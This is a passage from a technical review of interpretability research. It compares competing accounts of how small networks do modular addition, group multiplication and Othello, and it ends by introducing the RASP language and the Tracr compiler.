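where n is the modulus. The required number of frequencies therefore grows only with the logarithm of n, or O(log n) in the usual notation. For δ = 0.156 and ρ = ½, the condition reduces to m > ln n, which is 4.1 for n = 59 and 4.7 for n = 113. This is close to the three to five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' networks at 113.

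But the agreement depends on the chosen values. Requiring a probability of 95 per cent raises the threshold for n = 59 to 6.4, and McCracken and colleagues say it isn't clear which values best describe a real network. The derivation is also closer to a heuristic than a proof. It replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2, which is never smaller, so it can overstate the right answer's lead.

In experiments with moduli up to 4,013 for transformers and 4,999 for MLPs, logarithmic curves closely fitted the number of frequencies that networks learned. The researchers changed the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the network's width along with the modulus, so the modulus may not explain all of the growth. The result also does not cover every network that adds. A network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding learns every available frequency, or 29 frequencies for a modulus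 of 59. A learned embedding or a second layer reduces this to a handful, and the paper does not explain why.

The claim that units respond to approximate cosets is hard to test on its own. The definition sets no useful limit on the number of steps, and the paper acknowledges that any sinusoidal unit satisfies the theorem about approximate cosets. The evidence therefore comes mainly from how well sine waves fit the units. When the researchers replaced units with fitted waves in networks of up to four layers, accuracy often stayed at 100 per cent, although deeper transformer layers also needed waves in a + b. The results for n = 66 support the remainder theorem more specifically, because exact cosets exist there and networks of every design tended to learn frequencies that have them. But networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others without exact cosets, so they were not carrying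 out the theorem itself.

### A disc in both networks

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and claim that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They compare four designs. MLP-Add feeds an MLP the sum of the embeddings of a and b, while MLP-Concat feeds it the two embeddings side by side. The other two are Zhong and colleagues' transformers, one with constant attention and one with learned.

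Their argument begins with the input to a simple neuron. Write θa for 2πfa/n and θb for 2πfb/n, the angles of the two numbers on the circle of frequency f. The unit's input, before relu, is

cos(θa + φL) + cos(θb + φR),

where the phases φL and φR set where the two waves peak. Expanding each cosine turns this into a weighted sum of four quantities: cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb. Together these record a position on each of two circles, and the set of all such pairs of positions is a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

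If φL = φR = φ in every unit, the input simplifies to

cos φ·(cos θa + cos θb) − sin φ·(sin θa + sin θb).

The units now receive only two quantities, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, and the points fill a disc. The clock needs products such as cos θa·cos θb, which no weighted sum of the four waves can produce. The theorem therefore rules out the clock only if its assumption of simple neurons holds.

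Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the units with frequency 17 in Model A and those with frequency 21 in Model B. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the units' inputs, and the points formed a disc, which nobody had reported before in a clock network.

Under the theorem, any departure from equal phases gives a torus, but the change from disc to torus is gradual. In a unit whose phases differ by an angle Δ, a share sin²(Δ/2) of the variance falls outside the disc. This share is 0.8 per cent when Δ is 10 degrees and 50 per cent when Δ is 90 degrees. Model B can therefore pass the 99 per cent test with phases that are only approximately equal.

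The researchers recorded the pair (a, b) at which each unit responds most strongly across many networks. Units with equal phases peak where a = b. They compared the distributions of these peaks using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is 0 for identical distributions. The distance between constant and learned attention was 0.0237 using peaks and 0.0181 using each unit's centre of activation. An appendix gives 0.0338 and 0.0210 for the same comparisons. The sample size also varies within the paper. The main text describes 703 networks drawn from the four designs, while two appendices say 703 of each design, or 2,812 in total. With either set of figures, the two transformers are close to each other and far from MLP-Concat, whose peaks spread widely.

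A separate analysis identified the shapes that activations form by counting their holes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed cavity. With 100 random starts for each model, first-layer activations mostly formed discs in MLP-Add and both transformers, and they formed a torus in MLP-Concat.

These results are good evidence that learned attention rarely completes the clock computation before the MLP, but they don't show that attention never multiplies. An appendix reports that some first-layer units in learned-attention networks combine the simple form with a wave in a + b, and describes attention as a weak non-linearity. Nanda and colleagues had also found two heads that multiplied.

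The clock also still describes the computation as a whole. Another appendix proposes that all four designs approximate the same map from the torus to a circle, and its formula for that map is the clock's pair of multiplications. The disagreement is therefore partly about where in the network the clock would have to appear. A network that completed the multiplication inside its MLP would have no clock-like circle in the MLP's inputs but could still have one in the outputs.

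### Testing the disc against the older metrics

If both transformers start from the same disc, something else must explain the large gaps that Zhong and colleagues measured between Models A and B on distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues calculated both metrics for their own networks, using every combination of a, b and c for gradient symmetricity instead of a sample of 100. The gap between the two MLP designs in the table helps in judging how large the other differences are.

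| Quantity | Constant and learned attention | MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | First distance as a share of the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair at which each unit peaks | 0.034 | 0.289 | 12% |
| Centre of each unit's activation | 0.021 | 0.261 | 8% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.208 | 1.249 | 17% |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.775 | 1.347 | 58% |

The two kinds of transformer overlap substantially in distance irrelevance, so Models A and B differ more than their designs generally do. The shared disc still doesn't explain why Model B scored 0.85, when a pure pizza would score 0. According to the paper, how well the frequencies complement each other and how far the units' phases move apart both influence the score in learned-attention networks. The paper does not measure how much either contributes to Model B's score. Yip and colleagues found that secondary frequencies can also make a pizza's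 logits resemble a clock's.

Gradient symmetricity is harder to reconcile with the claim that the two transformers are the same. The paper's text calls the distances on both metrics small, but its table labels a distance of 0.775 a very strong difference. The same appendix concludes that the transformers are "far from vector addition", although the main text reports vector-addition discs in both.

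The disc and the gradients describe different things, so both findings can be right. The disc describes activations for the 3,481 pairs of numbers that the network can receive. The gradients describe how the network responds when an embedding moves slightly, to a position that belongs to no number. Constant attention can only add the moved embedding to the other one, while with learned attention, the attention weights can also change. Two networks can therefore have the same disc on all real inputs and still respond differently to an intervention on an embedding. The newer work weakens the contrast between clocks and pizzas based on distance irrelevance, but much of the contrast in gradients remains.

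### Turning the MLP's explanation into a bound

Yip and colleagues explain how the MLP in constant-attention networks turns midpoints into logits, which neither the template nor the disc explains. In their account, the MLP's units approximate an integral by summing rectangles under a curve. They turned this account into a test. If it is correct, the units' weights alone should be enough to bound the error, without running the MLP on every pair of inputs.

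The calculation splits relu(v) into v/2 and |v|/2. The linear part, v/2, contributes nothing to the integral and is easy to handle separately. For the absolute value, the curve that the rectangles approximate has a slope of at most 2, so a rectangle of width d with its height taken at the midpoint has an error of at most d²/2.

In the network they examined most closely, the angles of the units at frequency 12 were 0.054 radians apart on average. With perfectly even spacing, the total error could not exceed about 0.17, while the integral has an average size of about 0.85. The real units are spaced less evenly, so the actual bound is looser. Still, an explanation must be right about how the units work together to give any useful bound this way, because the error depends on how the units divide up the circle. Yip and colleagues report that their results hold in another 150 transformers.

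### Matrices or cosets

A similar dispute arose over networks that multiply permutations. The 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five items form the group S5. A network receives two of them, x and y, and has to output their product xy, which is the result of applying y and then x. There are 14,400 possible input pairs, and as in modular addition, the experimenter knows the correct answer for every one.

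In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed an algorithm that generalises the clock. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each member, so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their product. A representation is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller ones. In the algorithm, the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them in its hidden layer and compares the result with every candidate answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, which gives the clock. The main evidence was that each unit's weights combine the entries of a single irreducible representation.

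Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and argued for a different algorithm. In S5, a typical coset contains the 24 permutations that send a given item to a given place, such as 1 to 2. Stander and colleagues found that the two inputs to a unit cancel when the product lies in the unit's coset. When the product lies elsewhere, the unit can become active and favour answers outside the coset, so together the units eliminate wrong answers.

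In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues conclude that both groups had described individual units correctly without explaining how the units combine. The matrix account doesn't explain how relu units carry out the central step, multiplication. The coset account requires a unit's inputs to cancel on its coset but doesn't rule out near-cancellation for many other products, which would prevent the network from eliminating those answers reliably. It also leaves out the output bias, a constant added to each logit, which is large in practice.

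### A circuit that fits both descriptions

Wu and colleagues found that the networks learn a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ only rearrange. They call this a ρ-set. In one network trained on the permutations of four items, the vectors formed the corners of a tetrahedron. For S5, the simplest set has five vectors in four dimensions. A complete circuit has one unit, or several acting together, for every ordered pair of vectors, and measures all the vectors along one fixed direction.

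Suppose there are three items, and the measurements along the fixed direction give items 1, 2 and 3 the scores 0, 1 and 3. The circuit then has nine units, one for each possible move "j goes to i". Each unit takes the score of the item that x sends to i, subtracts the score of the item that y sends j to, and applies relu. If xy sends j to i, the two items are the same, so the result is 0. A positive result lowers the logit of every answer that contains the move, relative to the other answers.

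Let x swap items 1 and 2, and let y swap items 2 and 3. Applying y and then x sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Three units are active: "1 goes to 1" has a value of 1, "1 goes to 3" has a value of 3, and "3 goes to 3" has a value of 2.

| Where the candidate sends 1, 2, 3 | Active moves in the candidate | Total penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 3, 1 (correct) | none | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 to 1 | 1 |
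| 2, 1, 3 | 3 to 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 to 1, 3 to 3 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 to 3 | 3 |

For any x and y, the correct answer receives no penalty, but every wrong answer does because it pairs some scores with others in the wrong order. If some of the differences are negative, others must be positive.

Both earlier descriptions fit this circuit. Each unit has a coset on which its inputs cancel, and all the weights come from one representation. Wu and colleagues prove that a single unit's incoming weights have both properties if and only if they have the form the circuit needs. The circuit also needs all units to use the same scores and every move to have a unit, and neither property ensures either of these.

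The new account also explained why networks in the earlier results learned one of S5's two closely related four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. Their matrices are the same size, but the smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the more commonly learned one and ten for the other. A complete circuit therefore needs at least 25 units for the first and 100 for the second.

### From an explanation to guaranteed accuracy

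Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed interpretation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must be valid even if the interpretation is false, though a poor interpretation can make it too low to be useful.

The program builds an ideal network that follows the interpretation exactly. For each input pair, it finds the margin, which is how much the ideal network's correct logit exceeds its highest incorrect logit. It then uses the differences between the two networks' weights to calculate an upper bound on how far the trained network's logits can depart from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than this bound, the trained network must give the right answer. In the three-item example the margin is 1, so errors that together change the correct logit's lead by less than 1 can't change the answer. The guaranteed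 accuracy is the share of input pairs whose margin exceeds the bound.

Exhaustive checking would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so a useful explanation has to save time. The ρ-set circuit saves time because its logits depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where z is the candidate answer and x⁻¹ and y⁻¹ are the inverses of the inputs x and y. The margin is therefore the same for every pair of inputs, and one run of the ideal network is enough to find it. For a group of size |G| and a network with m units, the new program takes time proportional to m|G|², compared with m|G|³ for exhaustive checking.

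The researchers trained 100 networks on S5 and compared three programs.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exhaustive check | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-set explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not given |

The average guarantee was 50.4 per cent, but the ρ-set explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for roughly half. On inspection, 45 networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the units did not all measure the vectors along the same direction. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. Others lacked units for some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, much as pizza networks approximate an integral.

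The other 55 networks had an average guarantee of 91.7 per cent. About ten of them were below 95 per cent although inspection had found nothing wrong, so a low guarantee doesn't prove that an explanation is false. Nor does the coset account's score of 0, because turning an informal explanation into a program requires choices, and Wu and colleagues concede that theirs may have been too pessimistic about what the account leaves open.

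High guarantees are more informative because they show that a particular network's weights are close enough to the proposed circuit for the circuit to account for its answers. The interventions that Stander and colleagues used to support the coset account were much weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks trained to add modulo 53, which can't use exact cosets because 53 is prime. As in Stander and colleagues' networks, flipping the sign of one input's embedding reduced accuracy to 0, flipping both signs left it almost unchanged, and replacing relu with the absolute value reduced the loss. The results therefore matched the coset account's predictions even in networks for which it could not be true.

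### The level at which two mechanisms are the same

Whether these networks share a mechanism depends on which differences one ignores. McCracken and colleagues ignore how the network combines the two circles, and at that level the clock and the pizza are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues consider that step, but they put the disc and the torus in one class because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc. That projection loses information. Modulo 12, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint in the disc but are different points on the torus. A description that treats the disc and the torus as equivalent therefore can't be used to predict which network with only one circle will do badly on these pairs.

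The meaning of "coset" also changes between levels. Wu and colleagues use a prime modulus as a case where the coset account must fail, whereas McCracken and colleagues treat prime moduli as ordinary examples of approximate cosets. McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks will learn such structures for every group. They base the permutation half of this conjecture on Stander and colleagues' account and do not cite Wu and colleagues' criticism of it.

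The appropriate level of description depends on what one wants to infer. The remainder template may be enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will learn. Predicting the effect of altering an embedding also requires knowing what attention does. Guaranteeing accuracy requires knowing how the units fit together, and a testbed's answer key can easily be too coarse for this. All the S5 networks that Wu and colleagues examined matched both the matrix and the coset descriptions. An interpretability method scored against either description could therefore get a perfect score on all of them, including the 45 whose circuits did not fit the only explanation that produced a guarantee.

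## Othello: black and white squares versus mine and theirs

Researchers agreed that the addition networks place numbers on circles, but disagreed about the steps that follow. For a network trained on the board game Othello, the first dispute was about the encoding itself. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The player then turns over the trapped discs. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and an occupied square stays occupied.

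In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network trained only to predict sequences memorises correlations or forms an internal model of the process that generates the sequences. They trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The network learns to predict a legal next move from the moves played so far, with no input describing the board, the disc colours or the rules.

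In games outside the training set, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues removed from the training set every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

A short program can replay the moves and compute the true board at every step, so the experimenter has task-level ground truth for all 64 squares. However, the network does not output the board, and the training objective does not require the network to store it.

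### Probing for black, white and empty

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the residual stream. Linear probes had error rates of 20.4 to 23.1 per cent, depending on the layer, compared with 26.7 to 28.9 per cent on an untrained network. Training the network therefore seemed to have added little that a linear probe could read. With a non-linear probe that had one hidden layer, the error fell to 1.7 per cent after the seventh layer, but stayed above 25 per cent on the untrained network.

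They then tested whether the network uses the board state that the probe decodes. For each test position, they chose one square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the non-linear probe decoded a different state for it. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore the old board from unedited activations. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N highest-scoring moves, counting the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed.

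With the best choice of layers, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on boards that legal play can reach, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that it can't. This is strong evidence that the network computes its moves from something like the board. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation is "nonlinear in an essential way".

### Relabelling the squares

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but changed the labels to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A disc that isn't flipped therefore changes its label with every move. Nanda had first described the paper's finding in a blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*.

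Linear probes could read these labels almost perfectly. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained a new network of the same size and found the same contrast, which they report in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. The table gives the percentage of squares each kind of probe read correctly. The first two columns of figures come from Li and colleagues, the third from Nanda and colleagues, and the last two from Hazineh and colleagues.

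| Layer | Original network: colour, linear | Original network: colour, non-linear | Original network: relative, linear | New network: colour, linear | New network: relative, linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 90.9 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 79.4 | 96.6 | 98.3 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 99.0 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
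| 6 | 78.4 | 98.2 | 99.4 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 76.9 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

The column headings in Nanda and colleagues' paper put their first value, 90.9 per cent, at the embedding, before any layer. The headings are almost certainly off by one column, because at the embedding the network has only the latest move and its place in the sequence, and the new network's values from layer 1 onward are nearly identical to theirs.

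With squares labelled "mine", "theirs" or "empty", a linear probe beat the non-linear colour probe at every layer. It also made interventions much simpler. To turn a disc from "theirs" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer, without gradient descent. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 with no edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the older method.

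### Colour is ownership combined with the turn

For each disc, let m be 1 if it belongs to the player to move and 0 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 0 if black is to move and 1 if white is. The disc is black if and only if exactly one of m and t is 1, so colour is the exclusive-or of ownership and turn.

Suppose the network stores m and t linearly, each along its own direction, and stores nothing else about the disc's colour. Any weighted sum of the activations then depends on m and t only through αm + βt + γ, for some constants α, β and γ. A linear colour probe must make this sum positive for every black disc and negative for every white one.

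| Player to move | Owner of the disc | t | m | Colour | What the probe needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | Mine | 0 | 1 | Black | α + γ > 0 |
| Black | Theirs | 0 | 0 | White | γ < 0 |
| White | Mine | 1 | 1 | White | α + β + γ < 0 |
| White | Theirs | 1 | 0 | Black | β + γ > 0 |

Adding the first and last conditions gives α + β + 2γ > 0, but adding the middle two gives α + β + 2γ < 0. No choice of numbers satisfies both, so no linear probe can read colour correctly across both players' turns.

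The argument also implies a rough accuracy for such a probe. A linear rule can get three of the four cases right, but if the cases are equally common, standard probe training produces a probe that gives black and white even odds in all four. The probe then identifies the empty squares and guesses the colour of the rest. Li and colleagues give 52.95 per cent as the error rate of always answering "empty", so about 47 per cent of squares are empty. (A footnote in their paper gives 47 per cent as the error rate, apparently confusing the two.) Getting all the empty squares and half of the others right gives an accuracy of 73.5 per cent, close to the 75 to 80 per cent in the table. The difference may come from discs whose colour is easier to guess. For example, the disc just played always belongs to the player who is not to move, so the turn alone determines its colour.

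Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either set of labels into the other. Li and colleagues' probe was non-linear, with a relu hidden layer like the small exclusive-or networks described earlier, so it could compute colour from ownership and turn even if the Othello network never does.

A linear probe for colour should work as well as one for ownership if the researcher probes only on one player's turns. "Mine" means black when black is to move and white when white is to move, so the colour probe's direction has the opposite sign on the other player's turns. A colour probe trained only on black's turns should therefore misread almost every disc on white's turns.

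The same reasoning explains why Li and colleagues' interventions succeeded. Each edit is made at a single position with a fixed turn, so changing a disc from white to black also changes its owner. The interventions confirmed that the network uses the board, but they couldn't show which labels suit its encoding. The advantage of the relative labels is that one fixed direction per square works on both players' turns.

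Nanda and colleagues label squares as mine or theirs according to whether the move number is odd or even. A player with no legal move has to pass, but the sequence has no token for this, so after a pass the labels are wrong until someone passes again. This may contribute to the drop in their probe's accuracy late in the game.

Relative labels fit the task because the rules are the same for both players. Hazineh and colleagues point out that a player can tell whether a move is legal knowing only which discs are their own and which are their opponent's. A network that stored colours would need two versions of every rule, or an extra step to convert colours to ownership. Both groups also found attention heads that attend only to moves by the player to move, or only to the opponent's moves, which is a natural way to start computing ownership.

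### A correct board with the wrong labels

Li and colleagues labelled the colour of every square correctly, and their conclusion that the network does not store colour linearly also appears to hold. Their mistake was to infer from this that the network stores the board nonlinearly.

A benchmark that scored methods on finding a linear direction for "black on E3" would have failed a method that correctly found a direction for "mine on E3". It would have rewarded a more flexible probe for computing something the network may never compute. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They add that even whether a representation is linear can depend on the quantity chosen. If a network that predicts gravity stored the square of a distance, its representation would be non-linear in distance but linear in squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses.

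The choice of labels soon mattered in evaluating sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, stands for something recognisable. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) scored such dictionaries on Othello-GPT and on a chess network of the same design. The chess network had learned from 16 million human games and made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time.

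Karvonen and colleagues' answer key lists properties of the board: 64 squares times two colours for Othello, and 64 squares times twelve kinds of piece for chess. They found that features usually tracked properties relative to the player to move, such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". The key still uses black and white, but they took activations only from the token just before white's move, where "white" always means "mine", so its labels are in effect relative to the player to move.

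Without this restriction, the scores would have been badly misleading. If the four combinations of disc colour and player to move are equally common, a feature that is active exactly when E3 holds a disc belonging to the player to move will coincide with a white disc there in half of its activations, and will be active for half of the white discs there. Board reconstruction, one of the two metrics, uses a feature only if its activations correctly indicate a property at least 95 per cent of the time, so a dictionary made up entirely of perfect ownership features would have scored 0 on it.

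With the restriction, the best dictionaries scored 0.95 for Othello and 0.85 for chess on reconstruction, which runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08 and 0.01 on networks with random weights. They did worse on coverage, which measures how well the best single feature matches each property. They scored 0.52 and 0.48, while linear probes scored 0.99 and 0.98. Many features may respond to common arrangements of several pieces, which helps to reconstruct the board but doesn't match any single listed property. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics depend on which properties researchers thought to list.

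An answer key could easily have omitted whether the latest move flipped a disc, but Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes can read this too. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for such a disc cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, which suggests that the network uses the information.

### How the network computes the board

The network stores "mine", "theirs" and "empty" along fixed directions, but this does not explain how it derives them from a list of moves. The program that supplies the ground truth replays the game one move at a time. The network can't do the same because, as Nanda and colleagues note, a transformer would need as many layers as there are moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves.

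The simplest part of the network's computation, telling empty squares from occupied ones, is also the best understood. A square is empty if nobody has played there, so the network only has to collect the earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues traced this to attention heads in the first layer, which copy information about each earlier move to the current position. For each move, the heads' output points away from the "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. After these heads and before the first MLP, a probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy, up from 76.8 per cent at the embedding.

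Ownership is harder because a disc can change owners many times. The case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes one small mechanism. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right because the opponent of the player now to move played A4, and that move had to capture something. A line of discs starting at B4 is a likely place for the capture, with another of the opponent's discs at its far end.

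However, the rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4. Suppose both belong to the player now to move, D4 is empty, and the move at A4 captured discs along a diagonal instead. No discs in the row were flipped, yet the rule still pushes B4 and C4 towards "theirs", so some other part of the network has to outweigh it.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argue that the network computes the whole board by adding up many independent rules of this kind, each covering a small part of the board. They found that the stored state of a square often changes back and forth from layer to layer, which is expected if rules with exceptions correct one another. They could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm. A commenter on the post suggested that a collection of rules may be close to the best this architecture can do. If so,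 calling the algorithm a "bag of heuristics" does not imply that training missed a better one.

### Testing the rules

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for rules by training a decision tree for each MLP unit. Each tree predicts the unit's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. The questions use "mine", "yours" and "empty", so the relative labels are explicitly part of the method. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of 2,048 units. Many units in layers 5 and 6 detect patterns that make a particular move legal.

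Replacing these units with their trees left the network's accuracy high, while removing them reduced it sharply. A finer test used squares where a move can become legal in two ways, for example along a diagonal or along a row. The researchers switched off the units whose rules matched one pattern, then compared the effect on positions with that pattern to the effect on positions with the other. For squares outside the central sixteen, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the matching cases and 0.76 per cent of the others.

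That is a tenfold difference, but the average drop in probability was only twice as large (0.062 against 0.031). Even in the matching cases, the network usually still treated the move as plausible. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that it has other ways of predicting the same moves. They offer their list of units and rules as known ground truth for testing other methods. However, the rules were inferred by one interpretability method, with a chosen tree depth and cut-off, rather than built into the network, and they leave out more than half of the units in layer 5. Another method's results could therefore differ from the list and still be correct.

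The network also may not always compute the full board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest at which the final matrix gave the correct set of moves. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the correct set of moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common as the game went on. The result was similar when the probes had to read correctly only the squares that make the moves legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough to find them.

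The stored board still matters at that stage. Editing it after move 30 left 0.11 errors on average, compared with 1.99 with no edit. The network may run a shortcut alongside the board calculation, or compute an early estimate that later layers refine.

Hazineh and colleagues also found a difference between storing the board and using it. When they edited one layer at a time, the edits changed the predictions mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had almost no effect, although probes there read 99.5 per cent of the squares correctly. The network has probably already used the board by then. In single-layer networks, a linear probe could still read about nine squares in ten, but editing the board did not produce the expected change in moves.

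### Other networks and other descriptions

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the synthetic games, each made illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. They then learned mappings between the final-layer activations of pairs of models and measured how similar the mapped activations were. On synthetic games, the similarity ranged from 73 to 97 per cent, which they regard as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes provided.

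The comparison is weaker evidence about the encoding. Its models had trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves in roughly a quarter to more than a third of cases. Final-layer activations also directly determine the predicted moves, so two models could have similar activations in that layer because they predict similar moves. The comparison does not test whether the models encode squares by colour or by ownership, or examine how any of them computes the board. It shows that many architectures can learn the task, but whether they share Othello-GPT's rules remains open.

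Even in the original network, the linear code has more than one good description. Singh and colleagues removed the directions that their probe used and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 per cent, the level of guessing among three equally common states. They conclude that the representation is unique, but the test excludes only a second linear copy and doesn't determine how best to describe the first.

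An ordinary linear probe treats the board as 192 unrelated directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead gave each square s a vector r_s and each state c a vector f_c. Their probe turns the activations h into a matrix B(h) and scores each combination as

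score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B(h) f_c.

In this probe, all squares share the same three state vectors. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, it reached 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probe. A standard compression of the ordinary probe to about the same size reached only 85 per cent, so the saving depends on separating squares from states. The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board. About 60 per cent of the vectors nearest to each square's vector belonged to adjacent squares, a much higher share than in control probes trained on artificial activations.

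Interventions with either probe left almost no errors, even when Lee and colleagues edited several squares at once. They also recovered nearly the same 192 directions from the new probe, so the interventions don't favor either description. They do not claim that the network itself builds the board from separate square and state vectors. An answer key could list 192 directions or a smaller set of shared parts, and the evidence so far supports both.

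## Compiled transformers: networks built from a known program

Researchers had to infer Othello-GPT's mechanism from its trained weights, and the evidence was consistent with more than one description. For a compiled transformer, someone first writes an algorithm as a short program, and a compiler then calculates weights that make a transformer carry it out. The program and the compiler's record of where it put each variable together provide the ground truth for the mechanism.

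### RASP, a language shaped like a transformer

In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed a small programming language called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program works on whole sequences. It starts with `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, which numbers the input's positions from 0, and builds all its other variables from these two. A function that produces such a sequence is called a sequence operation, or s-op.

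Like an MLP, an elementwise operation applies the same function at every position, using only the values at that position. On the input "xacx", the operation `tokens == "x"` gives 1, 0, 0, 1.

A program moves information between positions with `select` and `aggregate`, which together act as an attention head. `select` compares a key at every position with a query at every position and records which pairs meet a condition. `aggregate` then averages a sequence over the selected positions. `selector_width` counts the selected positions.

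The language leaves out whatever a transformer can't do. For example, it has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

This three-line program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The second line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages `is_x` over them.

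| Position | Token | Selected positions | Values of `is_x` there | `frac_prevs` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

### From program to weights

Weiss and colleagues used RASP mainly to reason about what transformers can compute and how many layers and heads they need. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights in six steps.

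1. Tracr traces the program into a graph. Here `tokens` leads to `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` lead to `frac_prevs`.
2. It works out which values each variable can take. `is_x` can only be 0 or 1, and with at most three positions `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed blocks. Elementwise operations become MLPs, and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
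4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that every variable exists before another block needs it.
5. It gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves that part for the variable throughout the network.
6. It merges blocks that run in parallel and writes everything out as ordinary weight matrices.

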